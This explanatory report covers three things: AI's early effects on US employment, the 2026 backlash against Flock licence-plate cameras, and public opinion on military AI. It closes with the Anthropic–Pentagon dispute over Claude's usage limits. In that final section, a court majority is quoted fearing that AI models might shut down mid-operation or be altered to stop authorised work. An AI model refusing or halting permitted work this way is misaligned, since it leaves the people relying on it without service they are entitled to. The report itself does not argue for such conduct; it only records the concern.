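In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the same damage in national data. They found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

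The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has tracked the whole labour market since 2025. Its October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI came into wide use. The lab's researchers were not surprised, because disruption by new technology has tended to happen "over decades, rather than months or years" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Study*).

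These results conflict less than they seem to. A gap worth about 1% of jobs, concentrated among people in their early twenties, would be hard to see in figures for the whole workforce. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager adds to the gap in the payroll data without ever being unemployed. The national surveys make it unlikely that AI has had a large effect on young people's unemployment so far, but they can't rule out that it is pushing some graduates into worse jobs.

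### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new non-profit, gives a much larger number. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place" (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

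RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the organization has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

The estimate extends the growth of 2005 to 2019 in a straight line, which gives about 33.4 million jobs today, while the actual number is 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so a little under half of the gap is jobs that existed and disappeared. The rest is projected growth that didn't happen. A different starting year could change the result considerably, and nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

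The fall of 700,000 is more reliable, especially since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period. The report also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. This agrees with the payroll data, though the decline is modest.

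### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

AI's effects are hard to measure because two other economic changes happened around the same time. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by the summer of 2023, which made borrowing and expansion expensive. Technology companies also cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Both changes hit software, finance and other office work, the fields where AI is most useful. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US researchers mention both as possible causes of the white-collar gap.

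They probably explain much of the early fall in white-collar employment, which began just five months after ChatGPT's release, before many companies could have reorganised their work around it. Even in late 2026, only a quarter of US workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites.

Neither interest rates nor the end of a hiring boom fits the payroll evidence as well. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap for young workers, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, so the end of the boom doesn't fully explain their later decline.

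A general hiring slowdown is harder to rule out as an explanation. When firms stop hiring for any reason, it hurts people who are just starting out rather than those who already have jobs. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a freeze would show up in the same age group where the payroll study found a gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. This weakens the objection, although the sample of teenagers and 20-year-olds is small and its results are volatile.

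AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers, but by less than the headline 19%. Its share of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is much more doubtful.

### How large could the losses become?

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI will displace up to 9% of American workers and that slower hiring will reduce employment by another 3%. His estimate in August 2025 was 6% to 7%, according to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so it doesn't cover a future in which AI can do almost any job. The 9% is about 15 million people over a decade, according to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026).

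The consulting firm McKinsey expects a change of similar size. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupations in the next decade. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces.

Displaced workers may find new jobs quickly, so the effect on unemployment depends on how many people lose their jobs each month and how long each takes to find another. If 15 million people lose their jobs evenly over ten years, that is 125,000 a month. If each needs six months to find work, 750,000 will be unemployed at any given time. The table gives the result for other assumptions, using a workforce of 167 million, the figure implied by Goldman's numbers.

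| 15 million displaced over | Time to find a new job | Unemployed at any time | Added to the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 months | 0.75 million | 0.4 points |
| 10 years | 12 months | 1.5 million | 0.9 points |
| 2 years | 6 months | 3.75 million | 2.2 points |
| 2 years | 12 months | 7.5 million | 4.5 points |

How much unemployment rises depends heavily on how quickly people lose their jobs. Even 10% unemployment, the low end of Amodei's forecast, would require about 10 million more unemployed people than today. The 15 million workers Goldman expects AI to displace could produce that increase if they all lost their jobs within 18 months and each took a year to find another. Reaching 20% would require nearly 27 million more unemployed people than today, which exceeds Goldman's total.

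Briggs thinks job losses from AI are likely to come in bursts. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy was growing. It fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations that past technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every point that the national unemployment rate rose. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027 and expects one more calm year. If this pattern holds, the record-low benefit claims of 2026 are a poor guide to what AI will do to jobs in the next downturn.

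Long searches for work are likely too. McKinsey found that more than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, while about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Only one in seven of the workers who need to change jobs could do so with little or no retraining. Goldman has already found lasting harm to displaced workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The harm is greatest for people aged 35 and older, who have kept their jobs more often than younger workers but have more to lose if they are laid off.

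## What do people fear about AI surveillance, and what have they done about it?

Americans' main fear about AI surveillance is that the government will track people who have done nothing wrong, and many communities have acted on that fear. Between the start of 2025 and late October 2026, 284 local governments ended contracts for cameras that read licence plates, and in November voters in Texas and Maine rejected such cameras. Much of this opposition is only months old, and people accept more surveillance when police use it to solve a particular crime.

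### What AI changes

Police have long collected more material than they could look at. A city that runs 55 video cameras day and night for a month records 39,600 hours of footage, which would take one officer about 20 years of full-time work to watch. Officers therefore watched footage mainly when they already knew where and when a crime had happened. Most people's privacy in public depended more on this shortage of staff than on any law.

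Image-recognition software removes most of the cost of searching surveillance images by turning each picture into a short description, such as "white van, roof rack, heading north", which a computer can search in seconds. Software can also cut the cost of searching personal data that government agencies buy. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. An agency that links those records to vehicle sightings and home addresses could look up who was near a certain clinic on Tuesday and where they live.

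Critics call this mass surveillance, which means collecting or analysing information on a whole population instead of named suspects. It doesn't require the most advanced AI. The cameras that caused the greatest outcry in 2026 use decades-old technology, with newer software to describe vehicles and a much larger network to share the results.

### From a photograph to a shared police search

A licence plate reader is a roadside camera that records passing vehicles in a database police can search. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, a company founded in Atlanta in 2017. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) puts the number of Flock cameras in the United States at more than 100,000. The company says its cameras operate in 6,000 communities, in every state but Alaska (PBS News, *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, 2026).

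The process has five steps:

1. The camera photographs every vehicle that passes.
2. Software reads the plate and notes the make, model, colour and distinguishing marks, such as dents and bumper stickers. It adds the place and time.
3. The system compares the vehicle with a list of wanted ones, such as stolen cars, and alerts police if it finds a match.
4. The record goes into a database, whether or not there was a match, and officers can search it later.
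5. Officers from other agencies can search it too, if they have access to the network.

Sharing records with other agencies greatly extends a camera's reach. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) reports that police in League City, a Houston suburb with 55 Flock cameras, used the system about 200 times a month, while more than 400 agencies had access to its records. Even if a city sets strict rules for its own officers, officers elsewhere follow their own department's rules.

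### How police have misused the cameras

Journalists and campaigners have documented several kinds of misuse. Two of the main sources are the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Both want to get rid of the cameras, so they have a reason to publicise the worst cases.

- **Stalking.** Officers have used the system to follow people they knew personally.
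- **Wrongful stops.** ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* describes a mother and her children whom police held at gunpoint after cameras wrongly flagged their car as stolen. In Colorado, an officer accused a woman of theft because of a camera record and refused to look at evidence that cleared her.
- **Speech and protest.** Kansas police used the cameras to pursue a man who had criticised their department in a newspaper. Research by EFF found that police had also monitored protesters.
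- **Searches aimed at particular groups.** The same research found discriminatory search terms for Romani people, and searches for women seeking abortions.
- **Access without permission.** In Pflugerville, Texas, public records showed that more than 400 agencies had used the city's system, although only 83 had authorisation.

Some of the most controversial searches may have been legal. Activists used a public records request to obtain Denver police logs, which show more than 1,400 searches made for the federal immigration agency ICE since June 2024. Whether that counts as misuse depends on local law and on what residents think the cameras are for.

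These cases prove that abuse happens, but not how often. Measuring the rate would require checking a random sample of searches, and even that could miss abuse because an officer can type a false reason into the search form. Even very rare errors add up in a network of this size. If 100,000 cameras each recorded 2,000 vehicles a day, one false alert per million records would mean 200 false alerts daily.

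### The police case and the evidence on crime

Flock says its technology has helped solve about one million crimes and reunite about 10,000 missing people with their families. *Flock cameras join data centers as a top AI boogeyman* (Solender, 2026) gives a weaker version of the first claim, that the cameras "aided roughly 1 million police investigations". Police can consult a camera record and still fail to solve the crime, or solve it with other evidence. Both versions come from the company that sells the cameras, and neither shows how many cases police would have solved without them.

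Individual cases show that the cameras can be useful. League City's mayor, Nick Long, cites the recovery of a missing 15-year-old. Mitchell Davis III, a police chief who leads an association of Black law enforcement executives, called removing the cameras "a huge mistake" in an interview quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Surveillance cameras becomes flashpoint in US elections*. He wants cities to keep them and hold officers accountable for misuse.

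Criminologists at George Mason University published a randomised trial in 2011, which is better evidence than a company's total. Police in two neighbouring parts of Virginia patrolled some high-crime spots with plate readers on their cars and policed other spots as usual. The readers had no detectable effect on crime. But the trial used only a few readers and tested whether they deter crime, not whether they help solve it. A dense network of fixed cameras might do better, especially at finding stolen cars. The claim that Flock cameras make communities safer is therefore plausible but poorly tested.

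### Should police need a warrant?

The legal dispute is about whether police should need a warrant to search license plate records. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private. In 2018 it held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's location. Plate records fall between the two cases, because each photograph shows a car in public, but a few months of them can resemble a phone's location history.

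The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, has brought federal lawsuits in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, to challenge warrantless use of the cameras. It wants safeguards such as a warrant requirement. Lawmakers could require a warrant for searches of past movements and still allow instant alerts about stolen cars, which would preserve much of what police value.

The ACLU published model rules in February 2026, but in September its representative told a Senate subcommittee that a complete ban would protect privacy best. The Pflugerville records partly support that view, since access rules don't help if nobody enforces them. But the city discovered the problem because the system keeps a log, which could also be used to enforce a warrant rule.

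### What Americans think of the cameras

In August 2026, more than a third of likely voters still hadn't heard enough about plate readers to have an opinion. The table shows how quickly that changed. The Data for Progress figures come from Carbonaro's *How Flock Cameras Could Hit Home Sales*, and the YouGov figure comes from Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026). The other survey is Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026). Shares marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures.

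| Poll in 2026 | People surveyed | Against | In favour | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, August | Likely voters | 41% | 22%* | 37% |
| YouGov, August | 20,000 people | 46% | Fewer than 46% | – |
| Data for Progress, September | Likely voters | 52% | 24%* | 24% |
| Navigator Research, September | 1,000 registered voters | 53%* | 30%* | 17% |

Between the two Data for Progress polls, the share with no opinion fell by 13 points and the share against rose by 11, while support hardly changed. News about the cameras seems to have turned undecided people into opponents without changing many supporters' minds. The new opponents may still hold their views weakly, since they formed them within a month, during a run of stories about police officers stalking their exes. Similar coverage of rescued children could shift opinion back.

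Navigator is aligned with the Democrats and Data for Progress is progressive, but the YouGov survey also found more opponents than supporters. In Navigator's poll, 62% were concerned about the cameras, including 66% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 55% of Republicans. Only Republicans who identify with Donald Trump's MAGA movement leaned towards supporting them, by 46% to 40%.

More men than women were concerned about the cameras (67% to 56%), although women are usually more worried about AI. Part of the gap arises because 16% of women and 8% of men said they didn't know enough to answer. Among people who gave a view, the gap shrinks from 11 points to about 6.

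Navigator also asked people to choose their three main worries from a list of eight. The most common were the collection of information on people not suspected of a crime (33%), collection without consent (33%) and government tracking of daily movements (32%). Navigator concludes that surveillance is people's main concern, but no single worry dominates. If everyone had chosen three, the average share would have been 37.5%, which is higher than the share for even the most common worries.

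### Crime, immigration and protest

People's answers might change if a question mentions what the police are looking for. When Navigator's question mentioned crime, 55% sided with privacy, about the same as the 53% who simply opposed the cameras. But the privacy option was hard to disagree with because it described "constant surveillance" and "millions of innocent Americans". A question about finding a kidnapped child would probably get a very different answer.

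Immigration enforcement particularly worries some groups. Among Hispanic respondents, 29% put the sharing of drivers' information with other agencies, such as ICE, among their top three concerns, while 38% chose hackers and other unauthorised users. The published results include no comparable question about protests.

A proper test would ask randomly assigned groups the same question with only the purpose changed, such as whether police may search the records for a stolen car, an undocumented immigrant or someone who attended a protest. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much each purpose raises or lowers support.

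### Facial recognition and monitoring at work

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed about 4,100 British adults on facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Their support depended heavily on its purpose. Seventy percent accepted police use in criminal investigations, but only 49% supported it in day-to-day policing, even with safeguards. Fewer than one in ten accepted supermarkets using it to track shoppers.

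American support looked lower in a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, in which 46% said widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27% said it would be bad. But the 46% is close to the British figure for day-to-day policing, so some of the apparent difference between the countries may come from comparing a question about criminal investigations with one about widespread use. Both surveys also predate the Flock controversy, which may have changed opinions of police technology in general.

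In 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, strengthened a ban on police and other officials using facial recognition, according to Security Magazine's *The results are in*.

Many people also object to employers watching them. When Pew surveyed Americans in December 2022, 61% opposed using AI to track workers' movements on the job, 56% opposed using it to record when office staff are at their desks, and 51% opposed using it to log exactly what people do on work computers. Employees have fewer ways to act on such views than residents do, because they can't vote to remove their employer's software.

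### Government purchases of personal data

Most Americans also dislike the idea of government agencies using AI to search their personal data. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,251 likely voters, which Data for Progress conducted in March during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over access to the company's AI. Two-thirds (66%) said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' data, including a slim majority of Republicans (52%).

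Demand Progress campaigns against surveillance. The question also combined three things people may dislike: the government forcing a company to cooperate, unrestricted access, and the analysis itself. Someone could object to the force but accept the same analysis by a willing supplier.

The poll also covered Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Only 12% wanted Congress to renew it unchanged, while 37% wanted it to expire and another 37% wanted it renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data. The second 37% probably understates support for those restrictions, because people who want the law to expire may also want them.

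### The vote in League City

League City, a city of 120,000, was the first in Texas to ask voters whether to keep Flock license plate readers. The mayor proposed the vote after seeing residents of all political views on both sides of the issue. The city council approved it 6 to 1 in August, according to ABC13 Houston's *League City council puts Flock license plate readers on November ballot* (2026). Proposition A asked whether police should continue using the cameras, "as a nonbinding statement of voter preference".

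In October, the council unanimously promised to follow the result of the vote, making it more than advisory. Runnels (2026) reports in *Houston-area voters will get to decide fate of Flock cameras* that Long said the procedures would be ready and "there's no second vote needed". Long told the council that the cameras "definitely work, and they definitely have privacy concerns".

On 3 November, 25,436 people voted against the cameras and 21,673 voted for them, or 54% to 46%. These results were unofficial, and some returns from Harris County were still missing. *Texas Voters Rejected Flock Plate Readers* (Manney, 2026), an article on a conservative website, reports that the council had promised to cover or remove the cameras within 72 hours of the official result, but that Long ordered staff to cover them at once. *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) reports that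 the city then moved to end the programme. Flock said it would respect the decision.

The margin in League City was narrower than national polls would suggest. About 64% of people with an opinion in Navigator's survey opposed the cameras, ten points more than in League City. This part of Texas leans Republican, which may explain some of the difference. Voters there had also heard about local cases, and their votes, unlike survey answers, had consequences. Even so, a majority in a conservative suburb voted to take a tool away from its own police.

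### Other votes and cancelled contracts

York, Maine, also rejected the cameras that day. Residents had petitioned to put the measure on the ballot, and it requires voters' approval for any new surveillance technology. EFF's Lipton (2026), in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box*, says voters decided "overwhelmingly" against plate readers, which is too strong for a 54% result in the larger of the two places. Local anger about AI extended to data centres, and voters favoured limits on them in 40 of 41 local measures that day, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

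York was the only other place voting on Flock cameras that day, so no local vote went in the cameras' favor. Two votes are too few to predict what other towns would do, especially since places with strong opposition are more likely to hold a vote. The Texas cities of Kyle and Laredo plan more votes in May 2027, and campaigners in Auburn, Maine, submitted more than 1,800 signatures for a ban when they needed 1,568, as News From The States reports.

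Elected officials have sometimes supported the cameras. The city council in Conroe, Texas, voted 3–2 against putting the question on the ballot, according to ABC13 Houston's *Conroe City Council rejects proposal to let citizens decide* (2026). The ACLU's list of campaigns includes defeats in Ohio, where Athens County renewed its contract and Cleveland extended one for six months.

Most decisions to drop Flock's cameras have come from councils, mayors and police chiefs. The Institute for Justice counts 284 local governments that have done so, excluding those that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier. That is about 5% of the 6,000 communities Flock says it serves, so the network remains very large.

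Officials most often cite privacy and public trust, but money matters too. Hewitt, Texas, cited the loss of state funding, and Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the system had become "less useful" after other local governments left. This points to a weakness in Flock's business, because each departure makes the shared database less useful to everyone else and can encourage more cancellations.

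Two large Republican-led states have also restricted plate readers. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned the use of state money for Flock cameras and stopped new installations along state roads. Florida ordered the removal of plate readers from land beside state highways. But EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) points out that Florida's order doesn't cover city streets or shopping centres, and that Texas police can still pay for cameras with local, federal or private money.

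### A campaign issue for both parties

By September 2026, candidates across the country were criticising the cameras. In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor supported a ban. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, said the cameras had "no place" in the state. Three House Republicans introduced a bill to stop the federal government from buying them, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders called for an end to "AI mass surveillance".

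In Michigan, both candidates for governor spoke of balancing privacy with public safety, according to National Journal's *What the Flock is up with these cameras?* (2026). President Trump went against the trend and said of Flock's license plate cameras, "I like them", according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

In April, Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, said he didn't know what Flock cameras were. By early September he was promising to pause state funding for them and set up a privacy task force. His Democratic opponent, David Crowley, had ordered limits on the cameras in Milwaukee County, but Republicans accused him of having long supported police surveillance technology.

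## Which military uses of AI does the public accept?

Americans are evenly divided on using AI for military surveillance, and more oppose than support letting AI select targets. About eight in ten want a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But a majority would support developing autonomous weapons if other countries did so first.

### Four military uses

In intelligence analysis, software sorts and summarises messages, images and reports, and people decide what to do about the results. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists this among the tasks Anthropic's model Claude performs for the US military. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense.) *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for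 Congress, cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Rosen (2026), in a comment for the University of Oxford, mentions reports that the Pentagon also relied heavily on Claude in the war with Iran.

AI can also recommend targets, which a human officer then approves or rejects. In the best-known case, from Gaza, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems only help analysts. If the report is right, a human approved each attack but sometimes had little time to reject it.

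An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Evidence that such weapons have been used in war is limited. In 2021, UN experts reported that Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, had pursued retreating fighters in Libya. The experts didn't establish whether any drone had chosen a target by itself. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves for the last stretch of a flight, usually after a pilot has picked the target.

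Military surveillance means watching a population to find enemies in it. In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Israel was using facial recognition in Gaza to identify people in crowds and at checkpoints, and that the software had wrongly flagged some civilians. Surveillance of this kind is hard to separate from intelligence analysis, and a poll question about "surveillance" could cover either.

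Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not human approval of each attack. A commander can meet that standard by studying the area, checking that the attack would be lawful and then launching a weapon that finds its own targets.

### Support falls as AI gets closer to the killing

The first two rows of the table come from the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026. The next two come from a 2025 Gallup survey, which Vigers and Lall describe in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Gallup's partner for the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. The last row comes from a Morning Consult poll in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

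| Use named in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI in military surveillance for security purposes | 45% | 44% |
| AI to select military targets | 36% | 51% |
| Developing autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Developing them if other countries do so first | 53% | 32% |
| Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |

The 62% combines 49% who favor researching such weapons but not deploying them and 13% who oppose even research. Support is much lower than in Gallup's survey partly because ITIF's question covered deployment as well as development, and partly because respondents could choose research without deployment.

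None of these polls asked whether the military should use AI to analyse intelligence. But more people told Gallup that AI would improve the quality of intelligence analysis than said it would reduce it, and the same was true of detecting threats. Depending on the military task Gallup asked about, between 20% and 32% had no opinion.

Some people may take "select military targets" to mean software that suggests targets to an officer, and others a machine that chooses alone. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) suggests that the difference matters. The firm recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April, during heavy news coverage of the Iran war. Respondents leaned against AI in warfare in general, but more supported than opposed AI processing targeting data in Iran, and they distinguished between an analytical tool and a decision-maker. Some of that support may have been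 for the war or the troops rather than for the software. Several opponents cited the bombing of a girls' school as proof that AI targeting was already failing, though their answers don't establish whether AI had any part in that strike.

Answers vary less from one use to another when people are asked how concerned they are. In the ITIF poll, 54% were very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement, 53% about mass surveillance by the government and 56% about misinformation. All six items scored between 53% and 56%, probably because many people were expressing general unease about AI.

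### When a rival builds them first

In Gallup's survey, opponents of autonomous weapons led by nine points, but supporters led by 21 points when the question mentioned other countries. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, had found the same pattern in two survey experiments published in 2016. Earlier polls had asked about autonomous weapons without any context. Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different scenarios and found that support for developing the weapons rose when other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when that would protect American troops.

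Horowitz was testing the legal argument that public opposition makes autonomous weapons unlawful. Some campaigners based this argument on the Martens clause, an old principle in the laws of war that appeals to "the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Opposition that disappears once a rival is involved is weak support for the argument.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has relied on polls by Ipsos. In 2018, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed using these weapons in war and 22% supported it. A later round in 28 countries found almost the same split, 62% to 21%. The question fairly described the weapons as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, but didn't mention what an enemy might do. The polls measure what people would like if everyone had the choice, and they don't contradict Horowitz.

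It is unclear which answer is the better guide to what Americans would accept. In Gallup's survey, 87% thought a foreign government was at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Such an attack could be a computer virus rather than a robot, but many people probably think the condition in Gallup's second question is close to being met. However, that question didn't offer a treaty that would stop both sides. Someone could sensibly want to match a rival's weapons and still prefer that neither country had them.

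### The age gap

Young adults are far more opposed to military AI than older people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, Gen Z opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest group, people born between 1928 and 1945, supported it by 47% to 32%. The sample included few people that old, so their figures are rough. Gen Z opposed using AI for surveillance by 58% to 36%, while baby boomers supported it by 53% to 36%. Gallup found that men were more supportive of autonomous weapons than women, and Republicans more than Democrats.

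Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the results reflect people's doubts about AI and about who develops and controls it. Doubts about AI itself don't explain the age gap well, since Gen Z was no more worried about AI in general than baby boomers were. Attitudes to the armed forces, the government or the Iran war are more likely causes, though the poll doesn't test them.

### The case for and against autonomous weapons

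Much of the debate is about who is responsible for a mistake. A soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian can stand trial. If a weapon selects and kills the civilian by itself, the commander may not have intended the death, the programmer may never have heard of the operation, and nobody can punish a machine. Defenders reply that the commander chose to launch the weapon and should be held responsible if that choice was reckless, as with a badly aimed shell. This argument works when the commander could have foreseen the failure, but much less well when software behaves in ways its makers didn't expect.

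Opponents also doubt that software can tell a surrendering soldier from an attacking one, or weigh a target's value against the likely civilian deaths, as the laws of war require. Supporters answer that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion and revenge, and that a robot can hold its fire even if that gets it destroyed. Testing could settle part of this disagreement, but a lower error rate wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and get 2% of them wrong, which makes two wrongful attacks. If autonomous weapons get only 1% wrong but are so cheap that the army carries out 500 attacks, there will be five.

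Autonomous weapons can also react faster than people. A crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and warships have carried guns that can do it automatically since about 1980. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can complete its mission without a pilot has an advantage. Critics point out that guns for shooting down missiles aren't aimed at people, and that a treaty could allow them while banning weapons that are. They also worry that two automated systems could turn a false alarm into a battle before anyone on either side could intervene.

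Some supporters argue that autonomous weapons deter attacks, because a country without them might tempt an enemy that has them. Amodei partly agrees, saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are too unreliable for them. Critics reply that weapons which spare a country's own soldiers also make it easier to start a war, so they could encourage some attacks while deterring others.

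Two countries trying to deter each other can end up in an arms race, each building weapons because the other does. Campaigners want a treaty to break that cycle. Sceptics say that a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey it, and that cheating would be easy because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing how it looks. Governments did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely, but few generals thought they needed those weapons, whereas nearly every army can see a use for autonomy. Campaigners can answer several of the other objections well, but verification remains a serious problem for them.

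### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. Support for international rules is broad. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision.

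A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating them.

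The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog's summary of Guardian reporting, notes that the experts must also work by consensus.

The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026) and regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. A binding result in 2028 looks unlikely unless the United States and Russia change their positions, because the same rule will let them block it again. Willing governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but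 the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

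The company gave a different reason for each limit. It said that current models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which leaves room to allow them later. It said that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, which a better model wouldn't change. As the company described them, neither limit ruled out using AI to recommend targets to a human officer, which may be part of what 51% of Americans oppose. The dispute over weapons was mostly about future use. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon.

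On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the new language by 27 February. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to remove the limits. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

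Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and said military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal letter of 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Two days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

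The Pentagon had used two different laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). A federal judge in California suspended the first designation on 26 March and struck it down permanently on 27 August, ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the military remained free to choose another supplier but could not punish the company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

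An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judges also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems.

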